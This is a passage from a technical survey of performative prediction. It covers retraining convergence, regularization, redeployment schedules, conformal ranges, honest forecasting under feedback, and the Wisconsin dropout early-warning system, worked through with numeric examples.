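Curvature is the only number in the contraction factor that the bank can easily change, by adding a penalty on large weights. In an example without curvature from Perdomo and colleagues, a model has one weight between $-1$ and 1, the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $y\theta$. If the deployed weight is positive, so is $y$, and retraining picks $-1$. That makes $y$ negative, so the next retraining picks 1, and the weight keeps switching sign however weak the feedback is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$ with $\gamma = 0.2$ makes each retraining multiply the weight by $-0.5$, so a weight of 0.8 becomes $-0.4$, then 0.2, and so on towards zero. Zero is also the performative optimum here, so the penalty does not make the final model worse.

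Adding a penalty to stabilize retraining usually reduces accuracy, because the model now minimizes a different objective. For losses without curvature, Perdomo and colleagues propose the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, which pulls each version towards the initial model $\theta_0$. A larger $\alpha$ brings the stable model closer to the optimum of the penalized problem but moves that problem further from the original. To balance these effects, they make $\alpha$ roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when feedback is weak.

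When feedback is strong, the regularization needed to guarantee convergence makes the predicted risks less useful. In the credit simulation at $\varepsilon = 80$, even with the smaller $\beta$ of 2, the bank would need $\gamma$ above 160, about 2,900 times the original value. A model with zero weights has a loss of 0.69, so the penalty on the best model can't exceed that, which limits the length of its weight vector to 0.093. An applicant whose recorded features were all one standard deviation from the original average would then get a predicted risk between 43% and 57%. The model might still rank applicants usefully, but its probabilities would help little in setting interest rates.

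Whether a penalty harms accuracy also depends on which accuracy the bank cares about. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which deployment changes how strongly each feature predicts the outcome. In the simplest version, one standardized feature has a true effect of 1 before deployment and $1 + b\theta$ after the bank deploys weight $\theta$. If the bank adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to half the squared error, the stable weight is $1/(1+\lambda-b)$. The table gives the stable model's avoidable squared error.

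| Feedback $b$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Stable weight | Contraction factor | Avoidable error, deployed data | Avoidable error, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 |

Cyffers and colleagues judge models on the original population, partly so that a model doesn't score better by making people easier to predict. By that standard, the best penalty equals $b$. When feedback reinforces an existing trend, this penalty improves accuracy and speeds up convergence. When feedback weakens the trend, the best penalty is negative, which rewards large weights and slows convergence. On deployed data, however, any penalty in this example makes the stable model less accurate.

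### How often to redeploy

A bank can also choose how much it trains between deployments. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for a model that learns from one new case at a time. Greedy deployment releases a new version after every training step. Lazy deployment takes many steps on data collected under the current version before releasing the next, so it approximates full retraining. Both schedules approach the stable model if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$.

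Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. Suppose the bank wants the squared distance to the stable model to be 1/10,000. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment takes about 10,000 cases and 10,000 releases. A lazy schedule that uses $k^2$ cases before release $k$ takes about 100 releases and 338,350 cases. The extra data may be worth collecting, since each release burdens users and engineers.

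Greedy deployment also converges more slowly as feedback gets stronger. It behaves like ordinary training on a loss with curvature $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta$, which approaches zero at the theorem's limit. With lazy deployment, the data don't change between releases, so the curvature stays at $\gamma$ during each round of training. In the credit simulator, greedy deployment did better at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Lazy deployment did much better at $\varepsilon = 100$, far outside the range the theory covers, and waiting longer between releases improved its results further.

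These experiments assume that applicants respond at once and that the bank immediately learns who defaulted. Real lenders wait months or years to learn the outcomes of their loans, which makes strictly greedy deployment impractical. Greedy deployment will also produce small gaps between successive versions even if the model changes a great deal over a year, so a bank comparing schedules should measure the gap between versions a fixed time apart.

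### Uncertainty estimates

Feedback also affects the reliability of a model's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range or set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The usual method measures the model's errors on held-out cases and makes the ranges wide enough to contain the true outcome in 90% of those cases. This works if future cases resemble the held-out ones, but deployment can make them differ.

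In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) conclude that the amount of data needed for valid ranges once retraining has settled grows with $1/(1-L)^2$, where $L$ measures the strength of feedback. At $L = 0.9$, that is about 100 times as much data as with no feedback. They argue that at $L \ge 1$ no method can guarantee ranges that are both valid and informative. The intuition is sound, because in a loop with contraction factor $\rho$, a persistent estimation error returns in every round and adds up to $1/(1-\rho)$ times its original size. Shrinking an error tenfold takes about a hundred times the data.

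The constant $L$ limits how much the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model, whereas $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move, so $L$ is not the contraction factor. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that retraining contracts by $L\beta/\gamma$ and cite the credit paper's theorem, but that theorem does not support their claim.

A made-up traffic forecast shows the problem. A road has either no delay or a 10-minute delay, and when the forecast is $\theta$ minutes, the probability of a delay is $1 - \theta/10$. A forecast of 8 minutes leads to an average delay of 2, so the retrained model forecasts 2. That leads to an average delay of 8, and the forecasts alternate between 8 and 2 forever. Yet $L = 0.1$ and $\beta/\gamma = 1$, so the claimed factor is 0.1, which is below the supposed threshold. If the same forecast is measured in hours, $L = 6$ and the claimed factor is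 above the threshold. The factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 1 in either unit and correctly gives no guarantee of convergence.

Their main simulation supports the contraction factor better than their theorem does. It sets the average outcome to $0.3 + L\theta$ with normally distributed noise, so the quantity they call $L$ is actually $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ for squared-error loss. The event-based measure would be only about 0.4 times as large. For values of $L$ up to 0.7, the amount of data needed to bring coverage within 2 percentage points of its target grew roughly in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$.

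They also ran a regression version of the credit problem on the same Kaggle data. Ranges calibrated on historical applicants fell well below 90% coverage as manipulation increased. Retraining first and then calibrating on fresh data from the final model kept coverage close to 90% but made the ranges noticeably wider.

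## A biased coin: the settled model is not the most accurate one

A retrained credit model can settle within a few rounds, but the bank still needs to know how accurate the settled model is. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, an example simple enough to solve by hand. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells it as a loan problem.

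Each applicant has one feature $x$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. A model with weight $\theta$ predicts that the applicant will repay with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta x$. After deployment, the true probability is

$$\Pr(\text{repay}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)\,x$$

Here $\mu$ is the effect of the feature without feedback, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. When both are 0.2, applicants with $x = +1$ would repay 70% of the time if predictions had no influence, and 75% of the time under a model with weight 0.25. The other group is a mirror image, so the repayment rates below are for $x = +1$ only.

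### Retraining by hand

Squared-error loss is lowest when the prediction equals the repayment rate in the data. If the bank has deployed $\theta_t$, retraining therefore gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

Starting from a weight of zero, retraining gives weights of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each increase is a fifth of the one before. The weights approach $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. At that weight, the model predicts that 75% of applicants will repay and 75% do, so retraining changes nothing.

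To find the performative optimum, the bank would have to minimize the loss on the data each weight produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

Performative risk is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.333$. This model predicts a repayment rate of 83.3%, but only 76.7% repay. Its performative risk is 0.1833, still lower than the stable model's 0.1875.

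Retraining would move the model away from the optimum. On the data that result from deploying the optimal model, a weight of 0.267 fits better and appears to cut the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Once deployed, that weight has a loss of 0.1860, and further retraining raises the loss to 0.1875. A bank that tested each candidate model on its latest data would approve every step as an improvement.

### Why exaggeration pays

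Let $m = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, so that the repayment rate is $\frac{1}{2} + m$. The loss then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (\theta - m)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - m^2\right)$$

The first part is the error in the stated probability. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the bank knew the exact rate. This uncertainty is greatest when the chance of repayment is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

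| Weight | Predicted | Actual | Error | Uncertainty | Performative risk | Deployed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first retraining) | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 | 74% |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 | 80% |

Slightly exaggerating the stable prediction adds almost no error, because the error grows with the square of the exaggeration. Uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, so when the exaggeration is small, this reduction outweighs the added error. The optimal prediction is more accurate than the stable one because it makes repayment more predictable, even though its probabilities are wrong.

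The accuracy column counts a prediction above 50% as a "yes". Every model in the table predicts "yes" for applicants with $x = +1$ and "no" for the rest, so churn between any two of them is zero. The cosine between their single weights is 1. Accuracy still rises from 74% to 80% because the applicants behave differently. Of these consistency measures, only the model gap changes.

The model that predicts repayment with certainty is the most accurate in the table, ahead of both the stable model and the optimum. It correctly predicts the outcome for 80% of applicants, yet its squared-error loss is the highest of the four. A bank that chose models by deployed accuracy would therefore choose a more exaggerated model than a bank that minimized performative risk.

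### When certainty becomes the best prediction

In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this exaggeration for a single yes-or-no outcome whose probability responds linearly to the published prediction. When feedback is positive, that probability is a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the published prediction and $1-\alpha$ on the probability without feedback. The coin is the case where $\alpha = 0.2$ and the probability without feedback is 75%.

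Under positive feedback, the prediction with the lowest performative risk overstates the probability of the more likely outcome. If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the best prediction is always 0% or 100%. Weaker feedback can have the same result when the outcome is fairly predictable. For example, if $\alpha = 0.3$ and the event would happen 80% of the time without feedback, the best prediction is 100%, and the event then happens 86% of the time.

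Repeated deployment doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the outcome's probability without feedback is the average of last round's probability and a long-run value of 75%. Suppose also that the predictor gives each round's loss half the weight of the round before. With $\alpha = 0.2$, their formulas imply that the prediction settles at 90% and the outcome's probability at 80%. When feedback is strong enough, the best policy goes to an extreme, and the starting probability can determine which one.

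Negative feedback changes the comparison with ordinary prediction. With $\alpha = -0.2$ and the same 75%, the best one-off prediction is 64.3%, and the event then happens 67.1% of the time. If a naive forecaster announces 75%, the event happens 65% of the time, so the forecaster is less accurate and also shifts the outcome more. Over many rounds the naive forecaster's error disappears, but the forecaster still shifts the outcome more than the best one-off prediction does.

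These results assume that people respond before anyone scores the prediction. If the score comes first, there is no incentive to exaggerate a one-off prediction, but there is once later rounds count. With frequent updates and strong negative feedback, the outcome can swing back and forth indefinitely.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on the case. In Tsoy and colleagues' example of a drug with a placebo effect, an exaggerated forecast makes the drug work better but makes it harder to tell which drug is best. Their model covers only a single average and a linear response. They defend linearity as an approximation for weak feedback, so the findings about extreme predictions under strong feedback are the least likely to carry over to real systems.

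### How bad a stable model can be

In the coin example, settling for the stable model raises the loss by only 0.0042, or about 2%. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this increase can be arbitrarily large in other cases, and that a stable model can be the worst one available. Both can happen even when the loss has strong curvature and retraining converges.

Their example has data $z = \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss

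$$-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

The example can be read as a firm choosing how much to produce. Let $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, and let output $\theta$ range from 0 to 10. Each unit earns $z$, total cost is $\theta^2/2$, and earnings per unit rise with output, perhaps because the product is more useful when more people own it. The loss is then the negative of profit.

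At an output of 10, each unit earns 7.5 and profit is 25. A firm that treats those earnings per unit as fixed will cut output to 7.5 and expect a profit of 28.1. But at that output each unit earns only 5.6, so profit is 14.1. The next retraining cuts output to 5.6 and profit to 7.9, and both continue towards zero, the worst result in the range. The model gap shrinks by a quarter every round, and the cosine stays at 1.

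Retraining converges in this example when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The same stable point is the optimum when $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$ and the worst model when $\varepsilon > \gamma/(2\beta)$, so retraining always converges to the worst model when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Raising the maximum permitted output from 10 to 100 multiplies the shortfall by 100. The distance bound from the credit example does not rule out the worst model here, because it allows a distance of 15 and the output range is only 10 wide.

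Another of their examples uses ordinary squared error. The outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining settles on 10 immediately, with an average squared error of 100. The optimal forecast is 5, which is only half the true average but reduces the error to 50 because it makes the outcome less volatile.

### What it takes to find the optimum

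To find the optimum, Miller and colleagues propose the two-stage method from the bankruptcy comparison, which first deploys a variety of models to see how the data respond. They also identify conditions under which the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a standard search can find its minimum. For a general class of responses, this requires $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, which is half the limit for retraining to converge.

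In the coin example, the bank could in principle estimate $\varepsilon$ from two versions it had already deployed. Weights of 0.2 and 0.25 give repayment rates of 74% and 75%, which implies a slope of 0.2. But these rates are so close that estimating $\varepsilon$ with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 61,000 applicants per version. With weights of 0 and 0.5, it would take about 600. The bank therefore learns little about how people respond from consistent versions, and to learn more it would have to issue predictions that it knows are poor.

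Miller and colleagues also tested the two-stage method on the credit simulator. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ it was clearly more accurate than greedy or lazy retraining. They take this as evidence that stable models do worse even when feedback is weak. That conclusion is doubtful, because if they kept the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues used, the stable model and the optimum would differ by less than 0.4% of the optimum's length. Slow convergence is a likelier explanation. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, whereas retraining barely improved after 10,000 samples.

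### Should a predictor steer?

Miller and colleagues treat deployed loss as the real objective and stability as, at best, a way to reduce it. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe the optimum as typically more desirable because it has the lowest risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, however, still lists stability among the field's main aims.

The opposing view is that a predictor should describe the world it produces and not change that world to improve its score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, argue this for forecasters, including AI systems that only answer questions. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. People can base decisions on an honest forecast, but not on one from a bank that publishes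 83.3% when it knows the figure will be 76.7%.

In their bank-run example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the assumed response function, three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) would match the probability of a run after publication. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. A forecaster judged only on squared error would therefore do best by announcing that a run is certain, even though forecasting 10% would make a run much less likely.

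Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. Oesterheld and colleagues consider proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts when forecasts don't influence the outcome. With two outcomes, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, but only if the stakes differ enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that even with a penalty for detected misreporting, exact honesty is not the best strategy at any probability other than 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. The forecast is then honest at a stable point.

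An honest forecast can still lead to disaster. In the bank-run example, retraining settles at 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and at 90% from any above it. Both results are honest, but only one is good for the bank's customers. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, but answer that the forecaster at least has no incentive to pick the worse one, and that people could restrict such systems to questions with a single, desirable self-consistent answer. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions affect the data, but accuracy doesn't determine which outcome people should want.

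Miller and colleagues respond to the worry about steering by proposing to include its harms in the loss. For example, a lender could add a penalty for a high average default rate. The penalty would not affect retraining, which treats the data as fixed, because it depends only on the data. It would affect the model that minimizes performative risk. In the coin example, adding five times the squared change in the repayment rate from 70% would move the optimum from 0.333 to exactly 0.25, the stable value. So a sufficiently complete objective can reproduce the stable model, but someone has to choose the penalty, and a bank minimizing its own loss has no reason to choose one that protects applicants.

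The penalty also requires a baseline, which can't be determined from the data from deployed models. In Perdomo and colleagues' version of the coin, 70% of applicants would repay without feedback, and the stable model raises the rate to 75%. In Tsoy and colleagues' version, 75% would repay without feedback, and the stable model doesn't change the rate. The two versions would produce the same data whichever model the bank deployed.

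A rule that predictions must match outcomes would also have to cover the predictions people see, not only the ones the bank uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider an institution that shows people one model and uses another. In the coin example, the bank could tell applicants with $x = +1$ that they are certain to repay, which raises their repayment rate to 80%, while privately predicting 80%. Its private predictions would match the repayment rate exactly, and its loss would be 0.16, lower than at the performative optimum. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also find that self-imposed limits, such as a bank's concern for its reputation, don't protect users sufficiently, and they call for regulation of deceptive deployment.

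The honesty argument applies only when the loss measures the quality of a prediction. The firm choosing its output isn't forecasting anything, so the stable choice is no more honest than any other, and the firm loses profit by making it. For predictions, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to market power. They define performative power as the largest average change a firm can cause in people's data by changing its algorithm, and show that this power limits how much the firm can gain from steering. In a simple model of competition, two firms offering interchangeable services have no performative power, while a dominant lender or the only traffic service in a city could have a great deal.

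## School interventions: when no single model is stable

In the coin example, repayment changed gradually with the prediction, and in the same direction. Schools that use predictions to decide whom to help face a different kind of feedback. A student whose predicted chance of graduating falls just below a cutoff gets tutoring or counselling, while a student just above it does not. A small change in the prediction can therefore make the outcome jump, and if the help works, the prediction that led to it turns out to be too low.

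### The evidence from Wisconsin

From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools an estimate of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

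The system added a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each prediction and compared the resulting range with a cutoff of 0.785. It labeled a student high-risk if the whole range was below the cutoff, low-risk if it was all above, and moderate-risk if the range included the cutoff. The state advised schools to help high-risk students first. Students just above and just below a boundary between labels are nearly identical, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the effect of the label.

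Moving a student from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving a student from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Neither result rules out zero effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, another 2026 paper by Farina and Perdomo, cites the Wisconsin study as showing that students just below the cutoff are *much* more likely to graduate, which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

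The weak result may be due more to how schools helped students than to the predictions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023 to explore other tools.

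If the 4.8-point estimate is right, the effect is large enough to leave some students without a stable prediction. Suppose a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 78.5%, and one group graduates 76% of the time without help and 80.8% of the time with it. If the model predicts 76%, the school helps the group and 80.8% graduate. The retrained model then predicts 80.8%, the school stops helping, and the rate returns to 76%, so neither prediction matches the outcome it leads to. The same happens to any group whose chance without help is between 73.7% and 78.5%. Groups outside this range have a stable prediction. For example, a group that starts at 70% rises to 74.8% with help and keeps qualifying for it.

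### Retraining on the latest data or on all of it

Perdomo and colleagues reduce the problem to a model that makes one prediction $\theta$, between 0 and 1, for everyone, with squared error as the loss. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the outcome $z$ is 1 if $\theta \le \frac{1}{2}$ and 0 otherwise. For a school, this means that everyone graduates if the school helps and nobody does if it doesn't.

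A school that retrains on only the latest data gets the models 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each one fits its training data perfectly and is completely wrong once deployed. The contraction condition from the credit example can't hold, because an arbitrarily small step across $\frac{1}{2}$ changes the outcome by 1.

Suppose the school instead pools the data from every round, so that each new model is the average of all the outcomes so far. The table also includes the fixed-point gap, which is the distance between a model and the one the school would get by retraining only on data collected while that model was deployed. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to measure approximate stability.

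| Round | Model | Outcome | Model gap | Fixed-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 102 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

(Farina and Perdomo's printed formula has the models approach $\frac{1}{2}$ from below, which doesn't match their own rule for ties. The limit is the same.)

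The model gap shrinks towards zero even though no stable model exists. The reason is arithmetic:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{z_t - \theta_t}{t}$$

Each new outcome is only one of $t$ in the average, so the gap between consecutive predictions can't exceed $1/t$, however people respond. Cosine consistency doesn't reveal the instability either, since it equals 1 from the third model on. But the fixed-point gap never falls below 0.5, and churn in the school's decisions is 100%, because a prediction of 0.5 gets everyone help and a prediction of 0.505 gets nobody help.

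A model gap of exactly zero does not always mean that retraining has converged. If the school trains on the last two rounds, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, and the cycle 0.5, 0.5, 1 repeats forever. Some consecutive models are identical, but the next retraining produces a different one. Pooling recent rounds sped up convergence for Khorsandi and colleagues, but here no stable model exists.

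Wisconsin trained each year's model on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Consecutive models therefore shared four of their five cohorts, and a model's effect on students took five years to reach the training data. If the school in the cutoff example adopted this schedule after many years of helping nobody, it would help everyone for seven years, then nobody for seven years, and repeat the cycle. Each model would differ from the previous year's by at most 0.2.

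### A stable mixture

Farina and Perdomo's way around the problem, first published in February 2026 and revised that November, is to keep many models and choose among them at random. A mixture $\mu$ of models is stable if no single replacement would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta', D(\theta))$$

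Their method for finding one relies on regret. Suppose the school deploys $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ in turn and observes one case $z_t$ under each. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on case $z$, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

The school's regret is how much more it lost than it would have with the best fixed model, chosen in hindsight and tested on the same cases. A no-regret learner is a training procedure whose regret per round falls to zero on any sequence of cases, even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the current model.

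Over 100 rounds of the cutoff example, retraining on the latest data has a total loss of 100. A constant prediction of $\frac{1}{2}$ would have had a loss of 25 on the same outcomes, so the regret is 0.75 per round, and it stays at that level as the rounds continue. Pooled retraining has a total loss of about 27.5, so its regret is about 0.025 per round and keeps falling with more rounds.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that an equal mixture of all $T$ models misses stability by at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$, on average over the cases drawn.

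1. Pick any fixed rival $\theta'$. The mixture's disadvantage against it is the average, over the $T$ rounds, of the expected difference in loss on $D(\theta_t)$.
2. The learner commits to $\theta_t$ before nature draws $z_t$. The difference in loss on that one case is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected difference, and the estimation errors average to zero. (In technical terms, they form a martingale difference sequence.)
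3. The observed differences add up to at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T$, by the definition of regret.

None of these steps restricts how the data respond to the model. The no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to each model, so it also covers the ways students might react.

The rate depends on the loss. Here $G$ is the steepest slope the loss can have, $W$ is the largest distance between two allowed models, $\gamma$ is the curvature, $d$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant that depends on the loss.

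| Loss | Learner | Distance from stability after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | $\dfrac{3GW}{2\sqrt{T}}$ |
| Convex with curvature $\gamma$ | Pooled retraining or gradient descent | $\dfrac{G^2(\log T + 1)}{2\gamma T}$ |
| Squared error or log loss, no penalty | Online Newton step | $2\left(\dfrac{1}{a} + GW\right)\dfrac{d\log T}{T}$ |

In the cutoff example, $G$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the guarantee for pooled retraining is $(\log T + 1)/T$. That gives 0.056 after 100 rounds, about twice the actual figure.

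The school has to deploy the mixture itself rather than average its models into one. Averaging the first 100 models gives a single prediction of about 0.51. If the school deployed that average permanently, nobody would get help, nobody would graduate, and retraining on the new data would give a prediction of 0.

These guarantees hold for any feedback, but they require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a nonconvex loss in which every mixture of models misses stability by at least 0.25. Wisconsin's system combined random forests and boosted decision trees, which the guarantees don't cover.

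Time is a bigger obstacle. Farina and Perdomo's faster method needs roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments to get within $\epsilon$ of stability, and they prove that no method can do much better when $\epsilon$ is small. For a model with 40 weights and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 180 deployments, ignoring constants, but Wisconsin deployed only one model per grade per year. The result is much more relevant to a website that can release a new model every week and see the response within days.

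### Why not search for a single stable model?

The cutoff example has no stable model because the response jumps. When the response is continuous, a stable model often exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, but their proof doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

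Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient general method for finding a stable model. Once the contraction factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for them. Finding a stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is among the hardest problems in the class.

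Their argument disguises other problems as retraining. Take the loss $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 - \theta\cdot z$ and let deploying $\theta$ produce the data $z = g(\theta)$, where $g(\theta)$ is always an allowed model. Retraining then returns $g(\theta)$, so a stable model is a fixed point of $g$. Now take any function $F$ whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

$$g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\theta + \lambda F(\theta)$$

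This $g$ has the same fixed points as $F$. If $\lambda$ is small, the contraction factor is barely above 1, yet finding a sufficiently precise stable model would still solve the original problem. The model gap can also be small when $\theta$ is far from any fixed point of $F$, because each retraining moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $\theta$ to $F(\theta)$.

The problem remains hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly, but this is a worst-case result that needs many parameters. With one weight and a continuous response, a school could deploy the midpoint of the allowed range, see whether retraining raises or lowers the weight, keep the half of the range in that direction, and repeat. The credit simulation also settled at some contraction factors above 1. Mixtures avoid the worst case because they only have to be stable on average.

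### A stable system with unstable decisions

For the students who graduate 76% of the time without help and 80.8% of the time with it, pooled retraining would keep the prediction close to the 78.5% cutoff, sometimes just above and sometimes just below, so they would get help in about 52% of rounds. If the department then stopped retraining and used the resulting mixture of models permanently, the system would be perfectly consistent by any comparison between versions, because it would contain the same models with the same probabilities every year. But if it scored one of these students twice, drawing a model at random each time, the two decisions would differ about half the time.

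The department could choose which students this inconsistency affects. If it draws a model for each student, classmates with identical records may get different treatment. If it draws one model for the whole state each year, those classmates get the same treatment, but students with the same records may be treated differently the next year. Drawing once per student and keeping that model until graduation would prevent reversals caused by a new draw, but classmates with identical records could still be treated differently.

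There is a reasonable case for accepting this. Schools can't help everyone, and students near the cutoff are so similar that small errors in the predictions already decide who gets help. A mixture makes this element of chance explicit and gives students known odds. A single model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Among Wisconsin students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

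A lottery would also show whether the help works. If 83% of students graduate with ordinary support and 87.8% with priority support, a lottery with about 850 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wisconsin labelled roughly 3,900 students per grade as moderate-risk each year, so a lottery among one year's students could have answered the question that nearly a decade of data had left unresolved.

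One objection to a random draw is that a student who misses out can't learn what to change, because an identical record might have succeeded under another draw. The high-risk label may also do harm, which makes it hard to justify giving it to someone because of a random draw. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former Milwaukee student who objects that with children labelled high-risk, "you're not even giving them a chance".

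Farina and Perdomo's mixture also applies the lottery to students who aren't close cases. It gives every model equal weight, including the earliest and worst. In a mixture of the first ten models, one student in ten would get a prediction from the model the school deployed before it had any data. That student might be far from the cutoff and in obvious need of help.

The most serious objection is that the mixture is stable with respect to the loss, which doesn't measure how many students graduate. In the cutoff example, the mixture's average loss approaches 0.25, the lowest any model can achieve, so Farina and Perdomo describe the limit as performatively optimal. But a school that always predicted exactly $\frac{1}{2}$ would have the same loss and would help every student, so all of them would graduate, compared with only half under the mixture. If the school can afford to help everyone,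 it should deploy that model, even though it is unstable, and not retrain it.

In many cases, a school would do better to remove the cutoff than to randomize over models. Suppose tutoring falls steadily from the full amount at a prediction of 73.5% to none at 83.5%, and its benefit is proportional to the amount. The 76% group then has a stable prediction of 78.4%, and each student gets about half the full amount. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the current prediction and the stable one by $-0.48$, so the prediction settles quickly. If the school can't give partial tutoring, it can hold a lottery and use the same scale to set each student's odds. Chance then affects only students near the old cutoff, and students with the same record have the same prediction and the same odds.

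Perdomo, Britton and colleagues suggest directing help to schools instead of individuals. They compared the 11% of students that each of two models rated least likely to graduate. In the group chosen using only information about schools and districts, 68% graduated, compared with 61% in the group chosen using individual records as well. They argue that the help would do about as much good in either group. Targeting schools would give classmates equal priority, but struggling students in successful districts might miss out.

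Another option is to predict what would happen without help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes this approach for organ transplants, where doctors could give priority to the patients who would die soonest without a transplant. For the 76% group, the correct prediction would stay at 76% whether or not the school helped, so successful help would no longer make the model look wrong. But training such a model requires records of which students got help, and Wisconsin didn't have them.

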